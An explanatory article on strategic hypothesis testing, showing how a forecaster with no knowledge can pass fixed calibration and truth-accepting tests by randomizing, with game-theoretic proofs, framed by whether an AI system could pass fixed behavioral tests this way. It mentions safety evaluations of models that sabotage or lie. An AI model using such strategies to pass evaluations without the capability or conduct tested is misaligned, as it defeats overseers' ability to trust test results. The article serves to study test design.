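# Can an AI system pass any fixed behavioral test by randomizing?

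## What a fixed test is and what randomizing means

Strategic hypothesis testing, a field between statistics and game theory, studies how to test probability forecasts when the forecaster may know nothing about the subject and may only want to pass. Olszewski (2015) proposed the name in a survey, *Calibration and Expert Testing*. The field grew out of surprising findings that a person who knows the test but nothing about the data can often pass by choosing forecasts at random, whatever the data turn out to be. The same possibility matters for AI systems because AI developers and government institutes also design tests in advance and rely on the results.

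The results depend on how randomizing can protect an ignorant forecaster. Suppose that for every claim a forecaster could announce, some course of events would make the test reject it. Although an ignorant forecaster would seem to be at serious risk, one who picks a claim at random may run only a small risk whatever happens, since the possible picks fail in different circumstances.

### An urn and two days of weather

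*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives the simplest case. Alice wants to know what is in an urn that holds balls of up to n colors, and Bob says he has looked inside. Following Karl Popper's view that a scientific statement must be open to refutation, Alice requires Bob to declare at least one color impossible. Then she draws a ball. If Bob names a color without having looked, she may draw that color. If he picks the color by rolling an n-sided die, his chance of being refuted is 1/n, whatever the urn holds.

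Two days of weather are like a draw from an urn with four colors, one for each possible history: rain then rain, rain then dry, dry then rain, and dry then dry. A claim is a probability distribution over these histories, which the forecaster announces before the first day. Three numbers determine the distribution: the chance of rain on day one, the chance on day two after a wet day, and the chance on day two after a dry day. A forecaster who states 60%, 80% and 20% gives the four histories probabilities of 48%, 12%, 8% and 32%.

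A test is a rule, fixed in advance, that compares the claim with what happened and returns "accept" or "reject". In one such test, the tester takes any claim, picks the history that the claim makes least likely (the first on a fixed list, if several tie), and rejects the claim only if that history occurs. The other three histories form the claim's acceptance set. The claim above gives dry then rain the lowest probability, 8%, so the tester rejects the claim 8% of the time even if it is true. Statisticians call such a false rejection a type I error.

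Testers want false rejections to be rare, but they do not know the true distribution, so they need a guarantee that covers every candidate. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) states this guarantee relative to a permitted set, the distributions a forecaster may announce, which is assumed to contain the true one. A truth-accepting test accepts the true distribution with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever permitted distribution is true. In the weather example, every distribution is permitted. Four probabilities that sum to one cannot all exceed 1/4, so the struck-out history never has a probability above 1/4, and the test is truth-accepting with ε = 1/4. An honest expert's risk of rejection is highest when all four histories are equally likely.

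A strategic forecaster knows nothing about the weather and wants only to pass the test. The forecaster prepares four claims. Each gives a different history no chance and the other three a chance of one third each. The forecaster then rolls a four-sided die to choose which claim to announce.

| Claim that the die selects | Rain, rain | Rain, dry | Dry, rain | Dry, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out rain, rain | reject | accept | accept | accept |
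| Rules out rain, dry | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| Rules out dry, rain | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| Rules out dry, dry | accept | accept | accept | reject |

Every row contains a rejection, so every claim can fail. Every column contains three acceptances, so rolling the die gives the forecaster a 3/4 probability of passing, whatever the weather does. The test guarantees an honest expert the same probability. A truth-accepting test is manipulable if a strategic forecaster can randomize in this way and pass with high probability on every possible history.

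The randomizer passes three quarters of the time, while an expert who truthfully states 60%, 80% and 20% passes 92% of the time, so the test does carry some information. But the gap shrinks as false rejections become rarer. If the test guarantees that an honest expert passes 99% of the time, and a randomizer can secure the same 99%, no expert can beat the randomizer by more than one percentage point. Ten days of weather have 1,024 possible histories, and if the tester still strikes out only one, the randomizer fails once in 1,024 attempts.

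Striking out more histories does not help either. With two of the four struck out, a forecaster who picks the pair at random passes only half the time, but in the worst case so does the honest expert. Olszewski and Sandroni make the same point with an urn example in which Bob must rule out several colors.

Fines don't deter the randomizer either. Suppose Alice pays Bob 1 for a claim and takes back 4 if the data refute it. The worst case for an expert is an urn with four colors in equal numbers. If Bob has looked in that urn, he gains 1 three times in four and loses 3 otherwise, so he breaks even on average. If he hasn't looked and rolls the die instead, he breaks even on average whatever the urn contains. Any contract that the expert would accept in the worst case is therefore one the impostor would accept too. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, reply that demanding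 refutable claims can expose worthless ones if the informed expert can acquire further information.

The order of moves matters. The tester publishes the test, the forecaster announces a claim, the events happen, and the forecaster passes or fails. A tester may want to learn whether the forecaster knows anything she does not. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) points out that if her test is manipulable, she can be nearly sure of the verdict before any data arrive.

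### Matching pennies and mixed strategies

The table is a larger version of matching pennies, a textbook game in which two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Like the second player, the forecaster wants a mismatch, which here means ruling out a history other than the one that occurs.

A pure strategy is a complete plan of action that involves no chance, such as "play heads". In matching pennies, every pure strategy loses to an opponent who foresees it. A mixed strategy is a single random choice among complete plans. A player who chooses by flipping the coin wins half the time against any opponent, even one who knows about the flip, because knowing the odds does not reveal the result.

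In a game of several rounds, a player can also make an independent random draw at each move. For an AI system, this is per-call randomization. Game theorists use the term "behavior strategy", which also allows the odds to depend on earlier moves. Flipping a coin once and playing that side for ten rounds is a mixed strategy, whereas flipping it again every round produces quite different sequences. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2023) cites a theorem of Harold Kuhn by which a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with an equivalent behavior strategy. In the coin example, the player flips in round one and then repeats the result. A player who cannot remember round one cannot do this, and neither can an AI system that handles each request in a fresh conversation, unless someone supplies the record.

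Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that language models mostly could not carry out a mixed strategy without help, even though they produce text by drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. Six models played a version of matching pennies in which one player's prize for matching on a particular action grew. The correct odds for that player stay at one half, because they depend on the opponent's prizes, which did not change. Yet at the largest prize, models that reasoned before answering chose that action in 95 to 99.7% of replies, much as human subjects had in an earlier experiment. In all 16 replies that Foster sampled from Google's Gemma 4, the model computed the equilibrium odds correctly but then argued for a single action.

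In a second task, the models had no opponent and were told which odds to use. When the odds were uneven, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the more likely option every time. Showing the models their earlier choices produced a different error. When asked for even odds over ten choices, Gemma 4 chose each option exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences. A fair coin would split evenly in only about 12 of the 48.

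A random-number tool fixed most of this. Haiku's average error fell from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1, about the error that perfect randomizing would produce in a sample of that size, and the other five models improved to a similar degree. In the game, though, some models often didn't use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions at the larger prizes. The theorems' assumption that a model can randomize is therefore realistic for a model with such a tool, but doubtful for the same model without it.

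### The minimax theorem

The obvious solution to matching pennies is to flip a fair coin, and the obvious solution to the weather table is to roll a fair die. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, covers games with no obvious solution. Hart states it in an unusual form that suits the testing problem. Let U(x, y) be the average payoff when player 1 uses mixed strategy x and player 2 uses mixed strategy y, and let v be some number.

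- Premise: for every y there is an x, which may depend on y, such that U(x, y) ≥ v.
- Conclusion: there is a single x* such that U(x*, y) ≥ v for every y.

This step is not valid in general. For example, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The step is valid here if each player has finitely many pure strategies and can randomize among them.

For each condition, Hart names a game in which it fails. Matching pennies is a counterexample when mixing isn't allowed, since each of the opponent's two choices has a winning reply but no single choice beats both. The other game is "choose the higher integer", which has infinitely many pure strategies. Against any mixed strategy, even one spread over all the integers, some number is high enough to win 90% of the time. But no single mixed strategy wins 90% of the time against all opponents, because an opponent can always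 choose higher numbers.

The premise has to hold even against an opponent who also randomizes, which limits what the theorem can guarantee. In matching pennies, the right reply wins every time against a coin that always shows heads, but no reply wins more than half the time against a fair coin. The theorem therefore guarantees a value v of only one half in this game.

In the weather example, player 1 is the forecaster, player 2 is the weather, and the payoff is the probability of acceptance. The forecaster can make infinitely many claims, but the test treats claims with the same struck-out history alike, so there are effectively four pure strategies. A mixed strategy for the weather is a probability distribution over the four histories. A forecaster who knew that distribution could announce it and pass with probability at least 3/4. By the minimax theorem, there is therefore a way to choose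 claims at random that passes with probability at least 3/4 whatever the weather. The theorem doesn't identify this method, but in this example the die provides it. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can achieve calibration, the agreement of stated probabilities with observed frequencies, and Hart gives a minimax proof of this result. As Pomatto (2021) recounts in *Testable forecasts*, the same reasoning leads to a general theorem about truth-accepting tests that finish in finite time.

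### Convex sets

The shape of the permitted set can affect whether the premise holds. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, but a horseshoe isn't, because the line between its tips crosses open space.

The points on the line between two probability distributions are mixtures of the two, so a convex set of distributions contains every mixture of its members. The distributions over two days of weather form a solid pyramid with four triangular faces, which is convex. Each corner represents certainty about one history. As an example of a set that is not convex, Pomatto gives the claims that put the first day's probability either below 25% or above 75%. Claims of 10% and 90% are both in this set, but their even mixture, 50%, is not.

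This matters because the true distribution might be drawn at random from the permitted ones. The expert's safe reply is then to announce the mixture of those distributions, but if the permitted set has gaps, that mixture may not be in it.

Announcing a mixture of claims is different from drawing one of them at random. The even mixture of the four claims in the table gives all four histories equal probability. The test strikes out one history for that mixture, the first on the tester's list, and a forecaster who announces the mixture is certain to fail if that history occurs. A forecaster who uses the die to draw one of the four claims fails on that history only one time in four.

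### Predictions and conduct

AI systems are tested on forecasts like these. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), an AI agent researches a question about a real event and returns the probability that the answer is yes. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, and also measures calibration. It has no pass mark, but adding one would make it a test in the sense used here.

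Most safety testing uses conduct tests, which examine what an AI system does. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) defines a behavioral alignment test as a finite procedure whose result depends only on observable behavior. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute used simulated deployments that give a model the opportunity to sabotage research. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 frontier models in 904 scenarios, partly because a model can answer correctly that lying is wrong and still lie when telling the truth has a downside.

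The theorems are about the first kind of test, in which a forecaster announces a claim and then events outside the forecaster's control either support it or don't. In a conduct test, the system announces nothing and is judged on its own behavior. There is no true distribution for the test to accept, so an argument that extends the theorems to conduct tests needs another reason why a system that knew what was coming would pass.

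## How an ignorant forecaster passes the calibration test

The weather test above ends after two days. When a forecaster has stated a chance of rain every day for years, testers usually check the record for calibration. It should have rained on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for other percentages. Real forecasters can fail this check badly. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

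The calibration score turns the record into one number. Suppose that over T days a forecaster has announced the forecast d on n(d) days, and that it rained on a fraction ā(d) of those days. The score is the average distance between forecast and frequency, where each forecast counts in proportion to its use:

$$K_T = \sum_{d} \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\bigl|\bar{a}(d) - d\bigr|$$

Suppose a forecaster says 70% on five of ten days and 20% on the other five. It rains on four of the 70% days and two of the 20% days, so the frequencies are 80% and 40%. The distances are 0.1 and 0.2, each with half the weight, so the score is 0.15. Counting rainy days gives the same answer. The forecasts implied 3.5 rainy days in the first group and 1 in the second, but there were 4 and 2. The total discrepancy is 1.5 days, or 0.15 of the ten.

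A tester can turn calibration into a test by announcing in advance how many days she will watch and what score she will accept. An expert who knows the true chance of rain each day should pass if the run is long enough. If the true chance is 70% on each of 100 days, the number of rainy days has a standard deviation of about 4.6, so the frequency of rain is usually within a few points of 70%. Over more days it tends to be closer. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a related theorem, that forecasters who hold consistent subjective probabilities and update them as they observe the weather must expect to be well calibrated.

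Knowledge therefore leads to calibration, but testers need the converse, that calibration is evidence of knowledge. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra ruled this out by showing that an ignorant forecaster can also be calibrated. Their technical report came out in 1991, but the paper did not appear until 1998. According to Hart, many journals rejected it without review because the result "cannot be true".

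### The minimax proof

Hart found a short proof in 1995, at a lecture that Foster gave in Jerusalem. It treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who picks the weather. On each of T days, the rainmaker chooses rain or no rain while the forecaster simultaneously chooses one of N permitted forecasts, the midpoints of N equal intervals. With N = 10, these are 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%. Both players remember all earlier moves, and the forecaster wants a low score. The game is finite but very large. Over 1,000 days, a complete plan for the forecaster has to name a forecast for each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 possible weather histories.

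To apply the minimax theorem, Hart first supposes that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's mixed strategy. Each day the forecaster can then compute the chance of rain given the history and announce the nearest permitted forecast. Rounding moves a forecast by at most 1/(2N), so it adds at most 1/(2N) to the score.

The remaining source of error is luck. Call all the days that received the same forecast a cell. On each of those days, the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) differs from its true probability by an amount that averages zero, whatever happened before, and has a variance of at most 1/4. The variances therefore add, and after n days the expected discrepancy in the cell is at most ½√n rainy days. The sum of these bounds over all N cells is largest when each cell contains T/N days, which gives ½√(NT). Dividing by T gives ½√(N/T), which is at most 1/(2N) once T reaches N³. Rounding and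 luck together then contribute at most 1/N to the expected discrepancy per day.

With N = 10, the run is 1,000 days. Rounding adds at most 0.05 to the expected score. With ten cells of 100 days each, the expected discrepancy is at most 5 rainy days per cell, or 50 over the 1,000 days, which adds at most another 0.05. The expected score is therefore at most 0.1. A forecaster who prefers the round numbers 0%, 10%, …, 100% has eleven cells and needs 1,100 days. Hart's tighter count reduces the 1,000 days to 760 by using the fact that the variance is well below 1/4 when rain is very likely or very unlikely.

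So for every strategy the rainmaker might use, the forecaster has a reply with an expected score of at most 1/N. By the minimax theorem, a single mixed strategy then guarantees an expected score of at most 1/N against all of them, and the forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the rainmaker. It works even if the rainmaker studies every past forecast and wants to embarrass the forecaster. Foster and Vohra quote the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that the more forecasts nature tries to discredit at once, the more room forecasters have to look good. This helps explain the result, because a forecaster who randomizes presents the rainmaker with many forecasts at once.

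### A procedure that a forecaster can run

The minimax proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a procedure that needs only a record of past forecasts and outcomes and a source of random numbers. The forecaster uses the grid 0%, 10%, …, 100% and tracks each forecast's error, which is the past frequency of rain on days with that forecast, minus the forecast. If any forecast has an error of exactly zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, the error at 0% must be positive, since it cannot rain on fewer than 0% of days, and the error at 100% must be negative. So somewhere on the grid, a forecast with a positive error is immediately followed by one with a negative error. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, each with probability proportional to the size of the other's error.

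Suppose it has rained on 36% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 37% of the days with a 40% forecast. The errors are +6 and −3 points, so the forecaster announces 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. Rain makes the record at 30% worse or the record at 40% better, depending on the draw, and a dry day does the reverse. With these probabilities, the effects cancel on average, except for a small remainder that depends on the gap between the two forecasts and not on the weather. In the long run, the expected score falls to at most half a grid step, here 0.05. The procedure uses no meteorology. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it only repairs the past record.

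Randomizing each forecast separately is enough to pass the calibration test, provided the forecaster can consult the ledger of past forecasts and outcomes before each draw. The draw must also stay hidden until the weather is settled. Otherwise, someone who controlled the weather could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. The same strategy defeats any forecaster who is not allowed to randomize (Dawid and Oakes, 1985).

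*A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2010) derives the result in about ten lines from a theorem David Blackwell published in 1956. Blackwell's theorem concerns games whose payoff is a list of numbers. A player can steer the average payoff into a convex target set if, for every mixture of the opponent's moves, the player has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set. For calibration, the list holds one running discrepancy for each permitted forecast, and the target is the set of lists whose entries have absolute values summing to at most ε. The condition holds because, if the forecaster knew the chance of rain, announcing the nearest permitted forecast would give an expected payoff in the target set.

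Mannor and Stoltz's bound also limits the chance of failing, whereas Hart's limits only the expected score. Suppose the tester accepts scores up to 0.1 and the forecaster wants to pass with probability 95%. Under Hart's bound, the simplest conversion, Markov's inequality, requires an expected score of 0.005, hence N = 200 and eight million days. In Mannor and Stoltz's bound, the allowance for bad luck grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the risk of failure. Cutting that risk from 5% to 0.1% raises the allowance by about half.

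Checking calibration separately on parts of the record can catch a forecaster who passes the overall test. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall but not on the odd days alone. But Foster and Vohra report that these separate checks don't make calibration harder to fake in the long run. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that, for any countable list of rules for choosing which days to check, an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated on the days each rule chooses. The list can include every rule that a computer program can express. Sandroni later proved the general theorem about finite tests.

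### How fast the error can fall

Hart's bound on the score shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many days. The rate comes from a tradeoff in choosing the grid, since a finer grid reduces rounding but leaves fewer days in each cell. Researchers usually multiply the score by $T$ and call this the $T^{2/3}$ bound. Nobody improved on it for more than two decades.

Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, got past that barrier by not always announcing the forecast nearest the true chance. If it has rained too often on the 60% days, then announcing 60% on a day with a true chance of 50% pulls the frequency of rain on those days back toward 60%. Even an expert who knows the true chances can therefore sometimes get a better calibration score by announcing something else. They studied these repairs through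 a board game. One player points to an empty cell in a row. The other puts a plus or a minus there, and may erase minuses to its left and pluses to its right. The signs that survive correspond to errors the forecaster has not repaired, so a strategy that leaves few signs yields a forecaster with a lower, and thus better, calibration score.

Their proof again used the minimax step and gave no practical algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in T. In October 2026, *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit value for the improved exponent, about 0.6629 instead of 0.6667. Ignoring constant factors, halving the score now takes about 7.8 times as many days instead of eight times as many.

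Fair coin flips show that no forecaster can guarantee that the score falls faster than $T^{-1/2}$. Dagan and colleagues raised this lower bound to about $T^{-0.456}$, so halving the score takes at least 4.6 times as many days. To prove it, they constructed a random weather process, fixed in advance, on which every forecaster does at least this badly, even one who knows the process exactly.

The tester therefore cannot use the gap between the bounds to screen out ignorant forecasters. By the minimax theorem, the lowest expected score that an ignorant forecaster can guarantee equals the lowest that a forecaster who knows the rainmaker's strategy can achieve against the hardest such strategy. So a standard for expected scores that is too strict for the ignorant forecaster is also too strict for some honest expert. A gentler measure, smooth calibration error, treats forecasts of 69.9% and 70%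 as nearly the same. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that the known rate for this measure, $T^{-1/2}$ per day, is the best possible.

### What calibrated forecasts are worth

A forecaster can thus be calibrated without knowing anything, and an informed forecaster can also be uncalibrated. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, separate the two qualities by splitting the average Brier score into a calibration part, which is like $K_T$ but squares the distances, and a refinement part, which measures how much the weather varies among days that received the same forecast. In their example, rainy and dry days alternate:

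| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster in the bottom row has seen the pattern and sorts the days perfectly, but assigns them the wrong probabilities. The forecaster in the middle row is calibrated but has not noticed the pattern. The uncalibrated forecaster has a much better Brier score (lower is better).

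Foster and Hart's simple rule corrects wrong numbers by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received that forecast. In the bottom row, 75% becomes 100% from its second use onward. The new forecasts beat the old ones by the whole calibration part of the old Brier score, a result they call calibeating, apart from a margin that vanishes with time. With eleven possible forecasts, the margin is at most 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. Applying the rule requires no randomizing and no understanding of the weather. But the rule relies on the original forecaster's sorting of the days, and the middle row has no useful sorting.

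The corrected forecasts may not themselves be calibrated, but Foster and Hart give a randomized version that is. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) shows that the fastest possible method for reducing the calibration error to ε while increasing squared error by at most ε² takes on the order of 1/ε³ periods.

Foster and Hart recommend that testers use the Brier score to identify experts. It rewards knowledge with a lower score, but no fixed pass mark reliably separates experts from ignorant forecasters. Someone who says 50% every day scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens, so any mark of 0.25 or above passes an ignorant forecaster. If rain really is a daily coin flip, an honest expert also says 50% and scores 0.25, so any lower mark fails the expert.

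Calibration is useful in itself to people who act on forecasts. In an earlier paper, Foster and Hart describe a traveler who hears the chance of rain in an unfamiliar city. If forecasts everywhere are calibrated, the traveler can follow one rule in every city, such as "carry an umbrella above 70%", or above 20% for someone more timid. Foster and Hart also describe a large online retailer that lost money after replacing an uncalibrated sales forecast with a calibrated and far more accurate one. The purchasing team had learned to buy more than the forecast amount and kept doing so for a while after the change.

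*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle that if forecasts are fully calibrated, the best rule for turning them into actions is to act as though they were true. The possible rules include ignoring the forecasts and doing the same thing every day, so someone who trusts a calibrated but ignorant forecaster does about as well, in the long run, as someone who knew the overall frequency of rain from the start and chose the best fixed action. This guarantee has some value, but in the alternating climate the best fixed action is to carry an umbrella either every day or never.

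Full calibration becomes impractical when a forecast covers many possible outcomes, because the data it requires grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Kiyani and colleagues therefore ask how a cautious person should act on a weaker guarantee. They consider every set of true probabilities that the guarantee allows and choose the rule with the best worst case. That rule is to trust the forecasts once they satisfy "decision calibration", which requires them to be right on average over the occasions that lead to the same action. Under weaker guarantees, the cautious rule can differ from simple trust. In tests on two data sets, it did better than simple trust when conditions changed in ways that the guarantee allowed, and only slightly worse when they did not.

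Several calibrated forecasters can be more useful together than any one of them alone. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) shows this with an example over 90 days. One expert gives a 1/3 chance of rain on each of the first 60 days and 2/3 on each of the last 30. Another gives 2/3 on each of the first 30 days and 1/3 on each of the last 60. If both are calibrated, it rained on 20 of the first 60 days and on 20 of the first 30, so the middle 30 days were dry. A person who prepares for rain whenever it is more likely than not makes 30 mistakes by following either expert alone and 20 by combining their forecasts.

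Guo and colleagues prove that a decision maker can learn to exploit such patterns without ever observing the weather if the combinations of forecasts come from a fixed distribution. They also show that no method can guarantee this without that condition. Ignorant forecasters who follow the ledger procedure choose each forecast in response to past weather, so their forecasts might not meet the condition.

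## The theorem that finite tests cannot reject a strategic forecaster

An ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test, so a tester may try to design a better one. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered every test that accepts or rejects based on the forecasts and outcomes up to a fixed date. He showed that if such a test does not reject correct forecasts, an ignorant forecaster can produce forecasts that it will not reject on any sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to testers who see the forecaster's whole claim before the first day, including forecasts for circumstances that never arise.

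Foster and Vohra illustrate the difficulty with a test that has to decide after one day. Suppose the tester is willing to reject honest experts at most 5% of the time. If the true chance of rain is 50%, an honest expert will say so, and a test that rejected this forecast after rain, or after a dry day, would reject the expert half the time. So the test has to accept "50%" whatever happens, and anyone can pass by saying it. Over ten days, a forecast of 50% every day gives each of the 1,024 possible histories the same small probability, so the tester can reject that forecast on as many as 51 of them. Someone who always says 50% can therefore fail the longer test, but the theorem shows that a forecaster who randomizes can still pass.

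### The statement

A finite test settles every claim by a date known in advance, though the date may differ from claim to claim. The theorem also requires the permitted set, called Λ in the formulas below, to be convex and compact. Convex means that every mixture of permitted distributions is also permitted. Compact here means that the set contains its own limits. If the probability of every finite history converges along a sequence of permitted distributions, the distribution with those limiting probabilities must also be permitted.

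Olszewski and Sandroni state the theorem as follows. Let ε lie between 0 and 1, let δ be greater than 0 and at most 1 − ε, and let Λ be convex and compact. Suppose a finite test accepts the true distribution with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever member of Λ it is. Then there is a way of drawing a claim at random, ζ, such that

$$\Pr(\text{the test accepts}) \ge 1-\varepsilon-\delta \quad \text{for every } P \text{ in } \Lambda,$$

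where P generates the history and ζ generates the claim independently of it. If the test guarantees an honest expert 95%, an ignorant forecaster can secure 94.9%, or 94.99%, or any other figure below 95%.

If Λ contains every distribution, it includes those that make a single history certain. The guarantee then holds for each history separately, as it did for the forecaster with the four-sided die. With a smaller Λ, the guarantee holds on average over the histories that P might generate.

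A smaller Λ does not necessarily help the tester. Olszewski and Sandroni give the example of exchangeable distributions, in which the probability of a record depends on how many days were wet but not on which ones. Picking a coin from a bag of differently biased coins and then flipping it every day produces such a distribution. The exchangeable distributions form a convex and compact set, so a tester who accepts only exchangeable claims still cannot tell an expert from an ignorant forecaster.

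### The proof

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who chooses ζ, and nature, which chooses P. Suppose ζ draws the claims Q₁, …, Qₖ with probabilities π₁, …, πₖ, and write A(Q) for the set of histories on which the test accepts the claim Q. The forecaster's payoff is the overall probability of passing:

$$V(P,\zeta)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i\,P\bigl(A(Q_i)\bigr).$$

For the die in the two-day weather example, V is 3/4 for every P.

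Next, suppose the forecaster knows P. Announcing P then makes V at least 1 − ε, because the test is truth-accepting. The remaining steps replace these P-dependent replies with a single ζ that works against every P.

V is linear in both choices. If nature uses an even mixture of P and P′, the forecaster's chance of passing is the average of its chances against P and P′, and the same holds for mixtures of two ways of drawing claims. Because Λ is convex, it contains nature's mixtures. As a result, nature gains nothing by randomizing, which Foster and Vohra think may be the deeper reason for the theorem.

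The proof uses the finiteness of the test to show that V is also continuous in P. The verdict on a claim depends only on the days before its deadline, so P(A(Q)) is a sum of the probabilities of finitely many finite histories. A slight change in those probabilities changes the sum only slightly.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem does not cover this game, because nature and the forecaster may each have infinitely many options. The mathematician Ky Fan proved a more general version in 1953. It applies if the payoff is linear in both choices and one player's set of options is convex and compact, with a payoff that is continuous in that player's choice. Nature's set Λ meets these conditions, and the forecaster's set needs only to be convex. Fan's theorem then gives

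$$\min_{P}\,\sup_{\zeta}\,V(P,\zeta)=\sup_{\zeta}\,\min_{P}\,V(P,\zeta).$$

The left side is what the forecaster can achieve by replying to a known P, which is at least 1 − ε. The right side is what the forecaster can guarantee with one ζ against every P, so it is also at least 1 − ε. "Sup" stands for supremum, a value the forecaster can get arbitrarily close to but may never reach. Some ζ therefore comes within δ of it, which proves the theorem.

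The allowance δ is unnecessary if all claims share one deadline. With a ten-day deadline, there are only 1,024 possible histories, so a test can accept a claim on only finitely many sets of them. Claims with the same acceptance set are interchangeable, so the forecaster has finitely many distinct options, and some ζ achieves the best possible guarantee exactly.

The theorem rests on these premises:

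1. The forecaster knows the test before choosing a claim. The right ζ depends on the test.
2. The test is truth-accepting for every permitted distribution. Without this, announcing P might not be a good reply to P.
3. The test reaches its verdict in finite time, which makes V continuous.
4. The permitted set is convex and compact. Pomatto mentions a convex set, studied by Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues, for which some finite test does stop ignorant forecasters. By the theorem, that set cannot be compact.
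5. The forecaster may announce any distribution in the permitted set. Someone who had to answer "rain" or "no rain" could not announce a mixture.
6. The forecaster may randomize, and the data do not depend on the draw.
7. The forecaster can find ζ. Fan's theorem shows that ζ exists but does not give a method for computing it.

The theorem does not require any regularity in the weather. The weather may follow a distribution in which each day depends on the whole past in a complicated way.

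### A test that rejects its own benchmark

The premises are sufficient for manipulation, but not all are necessary. Pomatto gives an example of a test that violates the second premise and is still easy to manipulate. The tester picks a benchmark distribution B that gives every history of n days a positive probability. She accepts a claim only if it gave the observed history a higher probability than B did. This likelihood-ratio test seems demanding because the forecaster's claim has to fit the actual data better than B.

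Let n be 10 and let B treat every day as a fair coin flip, so that each of the 1,024 histories has probability 1/1,024. The forecaster picks one history at random, calls it impossible, and divides its probability equally among the others, so each of them now has probability 1/1,023. That is only about 0.1% higher than under B, but the test does not require a larger margin. The forecaster fails only if the chosen history occurs, so it passes with probability 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%, whatever the weather.

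The trick works for any such benchmark and any number of days. If a claim rules out a history h and rescales the rest of B, it multiplies the probability of every other history by 1/(1 − B(h)), which is greater than one. The forecaster picks h at random from 2ⁿ histories, so it passes with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

Suppose the weather really is a fair coin flip, as in the benchmark, and an expert honestly says so. The ratio of the two probabilities is then exactly one on every history, but the test requires more than one, so the expert is certain to fail. The test is therefore not truth-accepting, and the general theorem does not apply to it. The ignorant forecaster still passes, and the expert could pass only by using the same strategy.

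A more lenient threshold makes the test fair to experts. Suppose the tester rejects a claim only if the benchmark gave the data at least 20 times as much probability. On those histories, the claim's probabilities are at most 1/20 of the benchmark's, and the benchmark's sum to at most one. So if the claim is true, the test rejects it at most 5% of the time. The theorem now applies, but the forecaster can pass without randomizing by announcing the benchmark B, which gives a ratio of one on every history. To prevent this, the tester would have to forbid B and claims close to it, which can make the set of permitted claims non-convex.

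### Unlimited data, but only the forecasts actually made

The theorem assumes a deadline, but part of the result holds without one. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a truth-accepting test can still be manipulated if it takes finite time to accept a claim but may take forever to reject one. They could not extend the proof to tests that reject in finite time but may never finally accept. Whether those tests can be manipulated depends on how much of the claim the tester can see.

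A weather service usually announces one forecast a day. Its record shows what it said after the weather that occurred, but not what it would have said after different weather. Statisticians call a test prequential if it uses only such a record. Calibration is one example. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a simpler one, which compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass it by saying 100% whenever the past forecasts add up to less than the number of rainy days, 0% whenever they add up to more, and 50% whenever the two totals are equal. The totals then never differ by more than 0.5, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency. The forecaster does this without randomizing or learning anything about the weather.

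Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass a test of this kind even if the tester waits for the whole infinite record before deciding. If the test accepts correct forecasts with probability at least 1 − ε, the ignorant forecaster can pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every infinite history, for any positive δ. The result requires the test's rule to be a Borel function, which roughly means that one can build the rule from conditions on finitely many days using countable combinations of "and", "or" and "not".

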